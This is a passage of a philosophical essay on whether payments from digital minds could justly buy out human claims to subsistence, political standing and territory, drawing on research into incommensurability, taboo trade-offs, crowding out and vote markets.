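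People move away from friends for better-paid jobs, and Raz does not count this as selling their friends. A job is one part of a life in which work and friends compete for time. Social convention gives a different meaning to taking cash in return for never seeing a friend again.

Raz goes further and claims that a friend must believe friendship and money to be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This incommensurability is called constitutive because the belief is part of what makes the relationship a friendship. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, doubts this, since surely a friend may think that a friendship is worth more than a dollar. Chang adds that incommensurability expresses no special respect for friendship, because money is equally incommensurable with friendship. Chang suspects that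 people who call friendship "incomparable" mean that it is enormously better.

Raz could answer that if friendship were simply better than money, anyone who chose money over friends would be acting against reason, and he does not think they are. Chang replies that some are, such as a friendless person who already has the necessities but pursues luxuries instead of company. Her criticisms of the required belief seem right. But she grants for the sake of argument that refusing the trade is part of friendship, and this weaker claim is enough to matter for takings.

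If a billionaire has your friend deported and then sends you a million dollars, you can keep the money without disloyalty, because you did not agree to the deportation in exchange for it. Nor can the billionaire claim that you would have agreed if offered the same sum beforehand, because a real friend would have refused.

This reasoning covers few human entitlements. A guaranteed income or a vote is still the same good even if its holder would gladly sell it. A homeland comes closer to being covered, at least for people who would regard an offer for it as an insult. Reiff treats incommensurability as a presupposition that people may adopt or reject, not as a truth about value. If Reiff is right, digital minds might not share the presupposition, and humans could not prove them wrong by pointing to the nature of the goods.

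### The argument against compensated takings

Goodin's distinction supports an argument that does not depend on incommensurability:

1. Taking something that a person is entitled to, without consent, wrongs that person unless something justifies it.
2. Payment can supply the justification only if it leaves the person able to pursue the same ends as before.
3. For some entitlements no payment can do this, because nothing that the money buys serves the same ends.
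4. So payment cannot justify taking those entitlements.
5. So taking them is wrong, however much the taker pays, unless there is a justification that does not depend on the payment.

A strict utilitarian will reject the first premise. The third premise requires only that the loss be irreplaceable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports James Griffin's point that people often confuse irreplaceability with incomparability. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate loses something that vanilla cannot replace, even if they clearly prefer the vanilla. The argument can therefore allow that a vote and money are comparable, and even that the money is worth more.

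Most disagreement will be about the second premise. Digital minds could pay enough to make people much better off than before, which is more than Goodin's economist asks for. Suppose someone takes a violinist's hand and pays her so much that she is happier as a patron of orchestras than she ever was as a player. She still has a complaint, because somebody else decided that she would stop playing. The example supports the premise, though it doesn't show how much her complaint weighs against other people's gains.

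### Why states may still take homes for roads

States take homes for roads and railways, pay the owners and rarely think they have done wrong. If the argument implies that all such takings are wrong, it is too broad.

In many of these cases payment does replace the means. Goodin thinks it matters less that a house has a market price than that the owner can buy another like it on the market. A family that receives enough for a similar house in the next street, plus the cost of moving, can carry on much as before.

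Money cannot compensate some owners for what they lose. When the Roskill Commission was choosing a site for a third London airport, it asked residents what price would be just enough to compensate them for moving to another area, and 8 per cent said that no price would. The economist E. J. Mishan thought a skilful interviewer might have got a figure out of them, perhaps five million pounds. Goodin replies that few people would deny being better off in some sense with five million pounds than with a house worth 5,000 pounds, but the money would not replace the friends they had left behind. He allows that the state may build the airport anyway if the other reasons are strong enough, but it may not tell these residents that they have no grounds for complaint.

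This answer still permits the road, but the digital minds could also use it to justify a taking. Goodin is a utilitarian about public policy, and the fifth step of the argument allows a taking if an independent reason justifies it. The digital minds could cite the ratio of 120 to 1 as that reason.

This reason is weaker than the case for a road in two ways. First, a road needs particular houses, and the other owners are secure once the state has built it, whereas the ratio would justify one taking after another until humans had no entitlements left. Anyone who accepts the first premise has reason to reject a justification that would abolish entitlements altogether. Second, a family that loses its house to a road can use the road, challenge the valuation in court and vote against the government. Humans who lost their political standing would lose these protections at the same time.

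Goodin's argument may be stronger than he made it for land that people value as a homeland. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article on the residents of small island states, applies his distinction to the loss of a homeland and concludes that both kinds of compensation fail. It adds that offering other satisfactions can make the harm worse. Ordinary farmland is much easier to replace, so the table divides territory into two rows.

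| Claim | Can payment restore it? | Can payment substitute for it? | Can payment only acknowledge the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Yes, if the new income is as large and as secure as the old one | Not while basic needs go unmet, since luxuries do not feed anyone | Only for harm already done, such as a death from hunger |
| Political standing | No, because money does not buy an equal share in making the law | Partly, with comforts that serve other ends | Yes, as redress for the wrong, ideally along with the return of the vote |
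| Territory: ordinary land | Yes, where similar land is for sale and the new title is secure | Yes, but seldom necessary | No |
| Territory: a homeland and the right to govern it | No for the homeland; perhaps in part for self-government, if the people receive land elsewhere | Poorly, and the offer may add to the harm | Yes, for whatever the people cannot rebuild elsewhere |

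## How people respond when offered money for what they will not sell

Raz thought that people who have friends would feel insulted if offered money to give them up. Since the 1990s, psychologists and economists have studied whether people take offence at such offers and whether a better offer would win them over. Their studies have covered votes, kidneys, disputed land and a nuclear waste site, and critics of markets often cite the results to support the corruption objection. No published study appears to have tested offers from digital minds.

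### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) defined a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse even to compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one, as when someone weighs a life against money. In a tragic trade-off, both values are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

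In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups to judge five ordinary purchases, such as buying a house or hiring a lawyer, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo. The nine included votes, the right to become an American citizen, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The taboo average covers all nine purchases, so outrage about buying votes may have been higher or lower.

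Liberals, conservatives and socialists all reacted strongly to the taboo purchases, but libertarians hardly minded them. The difference was large, though the analysis included only 12 libertarians. A digital mind's offer to buy a vote might therefore offend most people in a town and seem ordinary to a few.

The students also rated how willing they would be to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 5.6 out of 7 for those who had just read about the taboo purchases and about 4.4 for those who had not. Tetlock and colleagues call this effect moral cleansing. They suggest that merely thinking about such a trade may make people feel tainted and eager to reaffirm their values, but they accept that the list of purchases may also have convinced the students that such markets were a real threat.

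In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when Robert thought for a long time and then chose the equipment and salaries. It was 1.51 when he quickly chose to save Johnny, but 3.43 when he did so after long thought. When Robert had to choose between two sick children, people preferred him to take his time. People seem to object to weighing a child's life against money, as well as to the wrong choice. A citizen who asked for a month to consider an offer for her vote might lose some of her neighbours' respect even if she then refused.

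Tetlock reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert could have pointed out that better equipment would save other children. A digital mind that wanted a village's votes could offer to build a children's hospital and present the sale as a choice between self-government and children's lives. If such buyers were as persuasive as Bostrom and Shulman fear, a taboo might not protect people for long.

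### Offers for disputed land

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The survey asked people in the West Bank and Gaza about compromises that could change their own lives, whereas most early research on sacred values used American students and unrealistic stories.

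All the respondents opposed the compromises, but some also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify one. Ginges and colleagues call this group moral absolutists. The absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about four in five of the refugees.

Each respondent judged a hypothetical peace deal in one of three versions. The first contained only the compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third replaced that benefit with a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group considered two sets of deals, and the table shows one set per group.

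| Respondents | Compromise | Added material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family 1,000 dollars a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
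| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material benefit reduced opposition among respondents who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. Absolutists, however, felt more anger and disgust when the benefit was added, and were more supportive of violence against the deal.

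Symbolic concessions reduced hostility among the absolutists. Among settlers, adding a concession to the deal cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to a quarter of what they were without one. Among refugees, the odds of reporting joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. The concessions did not make people noticeably more confident that the deal would work, so they probably mattered because of what they acknowledged rather than any practical advantage.

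Absolutists also reacted badly to a version of the deal that would give the settlers a life of peace and prosperity, free from terrorism. A digital mind therefore could not count on avoiding offence by offering cures for disease instead of money. The money did not have to come from an enemy to cause offence, since the United States was paying in the settlers' deal. In an article published by Library of Social Science (2018), Atran says his research with Ginges and Medin has found that such offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

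All of these deals were between governments or peoples. A settler whose government sold the land would have to leave whether or not they agreed, so the deal is closer to expropriation with compensation than to a voluntary sale. Ginges and colleagues did not offer individual settlers money to move voluntarily, and some who hated the treaty might have accepted such an offer. Their results are more relevant to a community that sells its territory by majority vote. A generous offer might win over enough flexible voters to pass while making the absolutists angrier, perhaps violently so.

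It is unclear what digital minds could offer as a symbolic concession. In one of the students' deals, Israel apologized for wrongs done to the Palestinians and recognized their right to a state. A digital mind could likewise recognize a people's right to its homeland. But in several of the deals the other side gave up a sacred claim of its own, and digital minds may have no such claim to give up.

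### When payment displaces a civic reason

Offers of money can also make people refuse things they would have accepted for free. In a 1997 paper, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. According to Solving for Pattern's blog post *Crowding-out* (2013), when the question included compensation, acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent in a survey of 305 residents and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in a survey of 206. Offers went as high as 8,700 dollars per person, but the amount made no difference.

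Economists call this crowding out. An outside incentive, such as a payment or a fine, weakens a motive people already had, such as a sense of civic duty. The Swiss residents may have seen the site as a burden somebody had to bear for the country, and the offer of money may have made them see it as a bad deal.

Crowding out can reduce acceptance only if people have some other reason to accept. Half of the residents in the larger survey would have accepted the waste without payment, but hardly anyone would give a farm to digital minds for free. A payment would therefore have little goodwill to displace and would probably increase sales. The exception might be people who wanted to share land with digital minds because they thought the minds' lives mattered. An offer of rent could lead them to base the decision on the money instead.

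The most famous study of this kind, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), observed the effect of fines at ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait when they were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under three dollars) for parents more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

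In the six centres, late arrivals averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. In the four weeks after it ended, the average was nearly 19. Lateness did not increase in the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine gave parents information. Until then, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel their child. From the fine, they inferred that the worst penalty was a few dollars. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, and now saw it as a service they could buy. In the second explanation, Gneezy and Rustichini use the rule "Once a commodity, always a commodity" to explain why removing the fine did not restore the old attitude.

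If the second explanation is right, it supports one part of the corruption argument, that selling a good can weaken the practice that makes it valuable. If a town let digital minds buy votes for a trial year, its citizens might still think of votes as something to sell after the ban returned. The second explanation would also be a problem for Brennan and Jaworski's suggestion that good design can fix a bad market, since the effects of a failed design could last. If the first explanation is right, the lesson is narrower, because parents only learned that the centres were lenient.

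The effect is not well established. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, turned the Haifa study into a survey in which people read about a day-care centre and predicted how they would behave. People expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the change in moral attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. The survey does not refute the field study, because people can mispredict their own behaviour. But only six centres in the field study introduced a fine, which is a small basis for a general rule about money and morals.

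### Judging other people's sales

Much of the research concerns whether third parties would forbid a sale, which matters because voters and legislators decide whether to block an exchange. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 US residents whether they would prefer a system that paid kidney donors to the existing unpaid one. Each person considered one paid system, first supposing it produced no extra transplants and then at four higher levels, up to enough for every patient who needed one.

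Support for payment rose from 57 per cent with no extra transplants to about 70 per cent when the system met all the demand. But most people held the same view however many transplants were added, with about 46 per cent always in favour and 21 per cent always opposed. About 18 per cent moved from opposition to support as the number of transplants rose, almost two-fifths of them at the first increase.

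Support for paying kidney donors depended heavily on who paid, but whether donors received 30,000 or 100,000 dollars made no clear difference. As transplants increased, support rose from 64 to 77 per cent when a public agency paid and from 49 to 63 per cent when the patient paid. Respondents worried especially that making patients pay would be unfair to them, presumably because poorer patients could not afford a kidney. This fits Satz's view that worries about inequality explain many reactions that Sandel attributes to corruption.

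The 18 per cent give some support to a digital mind's case for a transfer, which also depends on how much good the transfer would do. But the kidneys would have saved human patients, and nobody knows how many respondents would value a gain in digital well-being in the same way. The 21 per cent would probably not change their minds even if they did value it that way.

In two studies, Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig (2021), in *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, asked 1,554 people about 51 kinds of trade, including kidneys, exemptions from jury duty and permits to have children. A repugnant transaction, in the economists' sense, is one that the parties want but others want to prevent. Leuker and colleagues analysed judgements of 21 characteristics and found that five broader dimensions described the repugnance:

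- moral outrage
- the need for regulation
- incommensurability
- exploitation
- unknown risk

Different objections need different remedies. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?* suggests protecting vulnerable people if the main worry is exploitation, and reducing and explaining the risks if the main worry is that they are unknown. A higher price might reassure people who fear that a digital mind is exploiting a poor farmer. But it would do little to reassure those who fear that nobody understands the consequences of selling political standing, and might make them more suspicious.

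According to the same press release, British respondents found trading in carbon emissions highly repugnant, although it is legal in Britain. Some of them may have had a good objection, but governments use such trading to reduce pollution. Repugnance is therefore weak evidence that a trade is wrong, and a critic of vote sales still has to explain why they are wrong.

*Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets* (Hild and Schmidhäuser 2026), the most recent study, tests the effect of inequality directly. In late 2025, 1,073 people in the United States and nine European countries read about kidney sales, prostitution, paid surrogacy, loan sharking and trade in waste between countries, and said whether society should prevent each deal. When buyer and seller each earned about 101,000 dollars a year, 35 per cent of answers favoured prevention. The figure was 39 per cent when both earned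 about 33,000 dollars, and 43 per cent when the richer person bought from the poorer. The seller's low income therefore does not fully explain the greater opposition to unequal deals. For the waste trade, the effect of inequality was small and may have been due to chance, so it is uncertain whether people react the same way to unequal deals between countries, which a sale of territory would resemble more closely.

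Hild and Schmidhäuser found that support for preventing kidney sales between a richer buyer and a poorer seller was 10.5 percentage points higher at a price of 15,000 dollars than at 150,000. Elias and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because they showed each respondent only one price, while Hild and Schmidhäuser showed two side by side. A rich digital mind might therefore reduce opposition to a purchase by paying well, though the richer buyer in Hild and Schmidhäuser's study earned only about three times as much as the seller, and a digital mind might have a million times as much.

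### Very large offers

Super-beneficiaries could offer far more than anyone in these studies did. Israel had about seven million people in 2007, so a billion dollars a year came to roughly 140 dollars per person per year. An absolutist who rejects that amount might still accept a hundred million dollars for moving house. Tetlock and colleagues note that people may say a value is infinitely important and then make choices that show otherwise.

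*Repugnant Transactions*, by Erkut and Kübler, describes the debate in Germany about Jens Spahn, a former health minister who publicly opposed commercial surrogacy but became a parent through surrogacy abroad. The paper asks whether people judge such trades differently once they are personally involved. If they do, surveys of people who are not involved are a poor guide to what those same people would do if offered a large sum.

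There is a little evidence from choices with real money. Elias and colleagues offered respondents an extra dollar if they let the researchers donate a dollar to a foundation that favours more compensation for organ donors. Of those who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4 per cent agreed, compared with 42.9 per cent of the others. Most opponents put their principles ahead of the money, but a dollar is a small incentive.

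Small payments may also be a special case. In another experiment, reported in *Pay Enough, or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini gave people a flat fee to answer IQ test questions and promised some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered the smallest bonus, a tenth of a shekel, did worse than those offered none. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would have made the Haifa parents punctual. Someone who would be insulted by an offer of a thousand dollars might be unable to refuse a hundred million.

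But a payment large enough to work can still displace other motives. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives* reports an experiment in which even strong incentives crowded out paid workers' other motives, though a minority of workers said the pay increased their motivation. Large incentives usually raise output, which can hide this loss. A digital mind might likewise pay enough to buy almost every vote in a town and leave the residents caring less about how the town is run.

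The corruption objection does not depend on people refusing such an offer, so it would still stand if nearly everyone accepted. But if critics cite people's outrage at small offers as evidence, the same people's acceptance of a large offer would count against the critics' argument.

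## Subsistence: whether a person may sell the means of staying alive

Some governments already stop people from selling their retirement income, even though subsistence looks like the easiest of the three human claims to buy out. The corruption objection hardly applies to food, fuel or a monthly income, and a large payment can buy plenty of each. The philosophers Michael Walzer and Henry Shue and the economist James Tobin offer different reasons for limiting the sale of subsistence.

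### Reasons for blocking the sale

Walzer's list of blocked exchanges includes desperate exchanges, or trades of last resort. A worker with no savings may agree to a sixteen-hour day to avoid hunger, and the next may then have to agree to seventeen. The eight-hour day, the minimum wage and safety rules stop workers from bidding against one another below a certain level. Walzer thinks these laws extend the ban on slavery to smaller losses. He admits that people will always argue about what counts as desperate.

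A farmer who sells her last field to digital minds because the harvest has failed is making a desperate exchange, and Satz would call her extremely vulnerable. A farmer with ten million dollars in the bank is not desperate, but if she sells every source of income and then loses the money, she will have to accept almost any job or loan she is offered. A community that blocks desperate exchanges therefore has some reason to block the earlier sales that lead to them, though the reason is weak if few rich sellers lose their money.

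Shue's argument does not depend on how desperate the seller is. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he calls a right basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. Subsistence is one of these rights, and he takes it to include clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and basic preventive health care. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Enjoying a right means being able to exercise it securely, which takes more than a law on paper.
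2. People without food or shelter cannot exercise any right securely. They may be too ill, and whoever controls the food can make them stop.
3. So a society that guarantees people any rights must also guarantee their subsistence.
4. So it is self-defeating to give up subsistence in order to gain some other right, because the other right will not be secure either.

In *Noxious Markets*, Satz borrows Shue's image of a "line beneath which no one is to be allowed to sink".

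Shue's argument counts against permanent sales more than against temporary sacrifices. A duty to guarantee people's food does not forbid them to refuse it, and people do fast. But someone who fasts can ask for food again later, which someone who has permanently sold the claim to it cannot do. It is less clear whether the argument counts against a sale at a very high price, since a rich seller seems to have secure access to food.

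Tobin's article *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970) defends what he calls specific egalitarianism, the view that a society may accept unequal incomes and still distribute certain goods more equally than people's ability to pay for them. Dimand (2003), in an article that takes its title from Tobin's, describes a program that would give poor families cash through a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold, and distribute certain essentials equally outside the market.

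The case for distributing a good directly is strongest when its supply cannot grow quickly. Suppose an island has 100 people and just enough food for 100. Giving the poor more money raises the price of food, and the rich can still outbid them, whereas giving everyone a ration lets everyone eat. The ration must also be non-transferable, because a ration that people can sell is a gift of money, and rich buyers could collect several. Banning resale has a drawback, as in Schelling's example of the carless family that cannot sell its petrol coupons. Digital minds that kept copying themselves could make land and energy scarce in this way, so Tobin's reason applies to rich sellers more easily than Walzer's does.

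### Limits that already exist

Section 207 of the US Social Security Act bars people from transferring their right to future benefits and bars most creditors from seizing them. The government can still withhold money for child support or unpaid federal taxes. A pensioner who gambles away this month's payment will still receive next month's.

Selling food stamps is also illegal in the United States. According to LibreTexts' *Food Stamps*, a textbook chapter, all states had to use electronic benefit cards from 2002, partly to stop such sales, but critics still complain of fraud. The trade is hard to stop because both sides gain. A family that would rather have 200 dollars in cash than 300 dollars in stamps needs only a shopkeeper willing to make the swap.

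American law is more permissive about injury settlements that pay out over many years. The injured person may sell future instalments for a lump sum, but the buyer owes a heavy federal tax unless a judge first finds that the sale is in the seller's best interest, taking dependants into account. A similar rule might suit sales to digital minds, since a judge could treat a seller who has other income differently from one who has none.

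Milton Friedman thought the state should not even make people save for retirement. Sandel, in *Justice*, quotes him asking by what right anyone stops a man who knowingly chooses a poor old age. One answer is that other people will probably end up supporting him. Kanbur remarks that people feel sympathy even for homeowners who lost everything in a flood after failing to insure against it. If the community would feed a destitute seller anyway, the buyer gets the income and the neighbours bear part of the cost. This answer is weak when the price is so high that the seller is unlikely to need help.

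### Whether enough money replaces the claim

The strongest objection to blocking the sale is that money buys food. If someone exchanges a guaranteed income of 20,000 dollars a year for a fund that yields 50,000, the fund seems to replace everything they gave up. *A Case for In-Kind Transfers* (Kelman 1986) notes that economists commonly tell governments to help the poor with cash instead of food stamps or medical care. A person with cash can buy the same food, or something they want more.

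An example with invented figures shows how a seller could become unable to afford necessities. The seller's fund yields $50,000 a year. Food, housing, heating and other necessities cost $20,000 a year, of which $5,000 pays for land and energy. If digital minds then bid up the price of land and energy tenfold while other prices stay the same, the necessities cost $65,000, more than the fund yields.

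| Dollars per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Land and energy in the basket | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Everything else in the basket | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Total cost of the basket | 20,000 | 65,000 |
| Income from the fund | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Left over | 30,000 | −15,000 |

The seller's income was two and a half times the cost of living at first, but no longer covers it. A sevenfold price rise would have been enough to use up the whole income. Cheaper manufactured goods might not make living affordable again. Even if digital labour cut the cost of everything else in the basket to a tenth, the basket would still cost 51,500 dollars.

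A larger payment gives more protection. A fund of 100 million dollars that returns 3 per cent yields 3 million a year, and land and energy prices would have to rise almost 600-fold before its owner went hungry. That is safe for most purposes, but if the bidders multiplied so fast that these prices doubled every year, the owner would go hungry in a little over nine years.

The seller could also invest in the things that are becoming scarce. Suppose a tenth of the smaller fund is in land and energy, and its yield rises with their prices. After the tenfold rise, that tenth yields 50,000 dollars and the rest still yields 45,000, so the seller can easily pay for the basket with the total of 95,000. This works for one careful person, but it cannot work for everyone in a community that has sold its land and energy to digital minds unless the buyers are willing to sell some back or let humans own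 shares in them.

A guaranteed basket therefore differs from a fixed sum, even one that would buy several baskets on the day of the sale. If the tenants in Satz's example of the Bangladeshi famine had paid their landlords in cash, the landlords would have had to buy rice at the new price like everyone else.

### Whether indexing closes the gap

The buyers could promise payments that rise with prices, but much depends on which prices they use. Suppose a seller receives 20,000 dollars a year, linked to a general index of consumer prices. If digital minds do most of the economy's spending, the index will mainly track what they buy, such as software and computing time. It might only double while the price of the goods humans need to live more than triples. The seller would then receive 40,000 dollars and need 65,000. An index based on those goods would avoid this, as long as the buyers adjusted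 the payments often enough. If they adjusted them only once a year, prices could rise so quickly that the seller could not afford food before the next adjustment.

Even a good index does not produce food. If digital minds buy half the farmland on Tobin's island and cover it with solar panels, the island will feed only 50 of its 100 people. Higher payments will raise the price of food, and the index will then raise the payments again. The spiral stops when growing food on the land becomes more profitable than using it to power digital minds, or when the payers default. Payments high enough to feed everybody would, in effect, reserve enough land for human food.

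Evidence from housing policy supports the same conclusion. *Pecuniary Redistribution Through In-Kind Programs* argues that building housing for the poor is likely to leave existing cheap housing less expensive than an equally costly cash program would. Low-income tenants in general gain, including those who do not move into the new buildings, and landlords lose. A promise to supply food and homes could likewise protect humans who had sold nothing, while cash payments to the sellers might raise their neighbours' rent.

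Indexing can close the gap for a few sellers if the index tracks the right basket of goods and the buyers keep paying. For a whole population, somebody also has to keep enough land and energy available for human use. If humans had an enforceable claim to that land and energy, they would still have their subsistence and would have sold only their surplus.

### A guaranteed income shared with minds that copy themselves

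Humans could also lose their guaranteed income without selling it. Shulman and Bostrom consider a tax-funded basic income for people who lose their jobs to machines. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to this income as humans do, and can copy themselves quickly, an equal payment to each must fall below what a human needs to live.

Suppose a country of one million humans spends 30 billion dollars a year on stipends. Each person gets 30,000 dollars, more than the 20,000 that a basket costs. Then 1,000 digital minds become eligible, and their number doubles every month.

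| Months later | Digital minds | Equal stipend per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 29,970 dollars |
| 9 | 512,000 | about 19,840 dollars |
| 12 | 4.1 million | about 5,890 dollars |
| 18 | 262 million | about 114 dollars |

The stipend falls below human subsistence after nine months, when humans still make up about two-thirds of the population. At Shulman and Bostrom's ratio of 120 to 1, a digital mind needs about 167 dollars a year, so after eighteen months the stipend is too small for digital minds too.

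Giving each mind what it needs, as Walzer would distribute medical care, would only postpone the problem. The million humans would receive 20,000 dollars each, or 20 billion of the budget. The other 10 billion would support 60 million digital minds, but their population would pass that number in the sixteenth month. Rationing by benefit would be worse for humans from the start because, as Shulman and Bostrom put it, the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year.

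The figures assume a fixed budget, but digital minds could also work and pay taxes. Shulman and Bostrom expect this to be of limited help, because if copying continues until wages barely cover the cost of running another mind, there will be little left to tax. But the owners of land and energy would be getting richer, and a government that could still tax them might maintain the stipends for longer.

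Shulman and Bostrom think that a lasting solution requires favouring humans to some extent, limiting copying, or both. To test whether a limit would be fair, they imagine that humans could put garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict this, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs. A bond seems fairer than a quota, because whoever decides to make the copy has to post it. At a 3 per cent return, a deposit of about 5,600 dollars would cover a digital mind's 167 dollars a year indefinitely, as long as energy prices did not rise.

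The prospect of dilution also makes buyouts less voluntary. A person whose stipend is about to fall from 30,000 dollars to 114 might gladly sell it for a single payment of 50,000. If the buyers are doing the copying, they have created the threat that makes the offer attractive, and the sale starts to look like a compensated taking.

### Selling a surplus and selling for other people

Kanbur judges how extreme a loss is by what a person has left, counting all their other resources. A trader who overcharges a poor family by a few dollars may push it into destitution. By the same test, selling a field threatens a farmer's subsistence only if the farmer has no other means of support.

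Measuring a surplus in goods is safer than measuring it in money. The seller with 50,000 dollars a year appeared to have 30,000 to spare, but had nothing to spare once the basket cost 65,000. A law could let people sell as much as they liked to digital minds, provided they kept a non-transferable claim to the basket itself. The rich could still make almost any bargain, and the rule would cost them little.

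Such a law would protect the sellers but perhaps not their neighbours. Shue describes a village where the owner of the best land grows a quarter of the black beans sold in the local market. A man from the capital offers him a secure salary and a ten-year lease if he will grow flowers for export instead. He and most of the region's larger landowners accept. The price of beans soars, the new equipment puts four of his six seasonal labourers out of work, and their children become severely malnourished. The landowner sold only what he could spare, and he is better off. The children would be just as malnourished if a digital mind had leased the land for solar panels. Limiting the pace of such leases might prevent this.

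Descendants are in a different position from neighbours. Parents may sell a field their children had hoped to inherit, because the field belongs to the parents. But a guaranteed income belongs to each person entitled to it, so a parent who signs it away "for myself and all my descendants" is also selling income that belongs to other people.

A government can accept a payment to abolish the guarantee for everyone, including people not yet born, who could later object that they never consented. Kanbur discusses a similar complaint about Nigeria's foreign debt of some 30 billion dollars. Critics argue that a later, democratic government should not have to repay what an illegitimate one borrowed. Future citizens would have a weaker complaint against an elected government that put the digital minds' payment into a permanent fund for them, provided the fund kept pace with the price of the basket.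 If their grandparents had spent the money, they would have lost their guaranteed income without consent or compensation.

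## Political standing: votes, citizenship and control of the law

People who have sold a guaranteed income can still vote for a party that promises to restore it, but people who have sold their votes cannot. Digital minds might gain control of the law by buying votes or citizenship, but they might also outnumber human voters or receive political power as a gift.

### The efficiency case and Satz's two answers

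James Tobin opposed vote sales, but he gave the best-known statement of the case for them. He wrote that "any good second year graduate student in economics" could prove that voluntary trades in votes benefit both sellers and buyers. For example, if a citizen who hardly cares about an election values her vote at $5 and a buyer values it at $50, any price in between leaves both better off. The gap between their valuations could be much wider if the buyer were a super-beneficiary.

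In *Noxious Markets*, Satz gives two reasons for banning such trades anyway. The first is that the poor would be much more likely than the rich to sell, so power would be concentrated among a few people. She notes that the secret ballot helps to prevent this, because a buyer who cannot check how someone voted cannot enforce the contract. Her second reason, which resembles Sandel's republican argument, is that a vote is not a private asset, because citizens vote after deliberating together about the common good. This reason would apply even if the rich did not buy up all the votes.

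Making every human rich would weaken the worry about poor sellers but not the worry about concentrated power, since the buyers could still end up with most of the votes. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) gives some theoretical support for the worry about power. It models people who can trade votes before deciding a yes-or-no question. In the equilibrium it describes, one person ends up controlling the decision whenever anyone trades. In large groups, this makes people worse off on the whole than ordinary majority voting does.

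### A defense of vote markets and a reply

Satz wrote that no one defends the outright sale of votes. Freiman (2014), in *Vote Markets*, set out to do so. Besides the gains from trade, he offers three arguments for legalization:

- Citizens may already vote out of greed, ignorance or racism, so anyone who wants to stop them from selling needs a special reason.
- A market would register how much people care. In an ordinary election, 50.01 per cent of voters who barely prefer one candidate can defeat 49.99 per cent who would emigrate if that candidate won.
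- Democracies tolerate similar practices. Legislators trade votes with one another, and candidates promise subsidies to Iowa corn farmers.

The argument about how much people care is the weakest of these if the buyers are digital minds. Freiman concedes that money is a poor measure of preferences when some people are much richer than others. He suggests capping the price of a vote and the amount anyone may spend on votes. He also argues that if regulation can keep wealth from dominating politics now, it should work just as well once votes are for sale.

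Archer and Wilson (2014), in *Against Vote Markets*, reply that the ban on selling votes may itself be one of the regulations that limit the political influence of wealth. Similarly, someone who wants to repeal gun controls cannot promise that existing regulations will hold down violent crime, because gun controls are among those regulations. Archer and Wilson add that the state can even out campaign money by funding parties from taxes, but it cannot even out the temptation to sell votes, because the same offer means more to a poor voter than to a rich one. They also argue that a state may tolerate some unequal influence for the sake of free speech, whereas a vote market serves no comparable value. Freiman could answer that it serves the liberty to use one's vote as one likes, but their first argument still defeats his claim that regulation would work equally well.

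Strict limits on buying votes might keep the rich from taking over, but they would also remove much of the reason for having a market. *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (2017) argues this about a restricted market proposed by James Stacey Taylor. A limit of two votes per buyer, for example, would stop digital minds from buying an election, but it would also stop people who would emigrate if they lost. Freiman does not consider his case for vote markets conclusive, and accepts that sufficiently bad election results could justify a ban.

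### Buying 101 votes for 101 dollars

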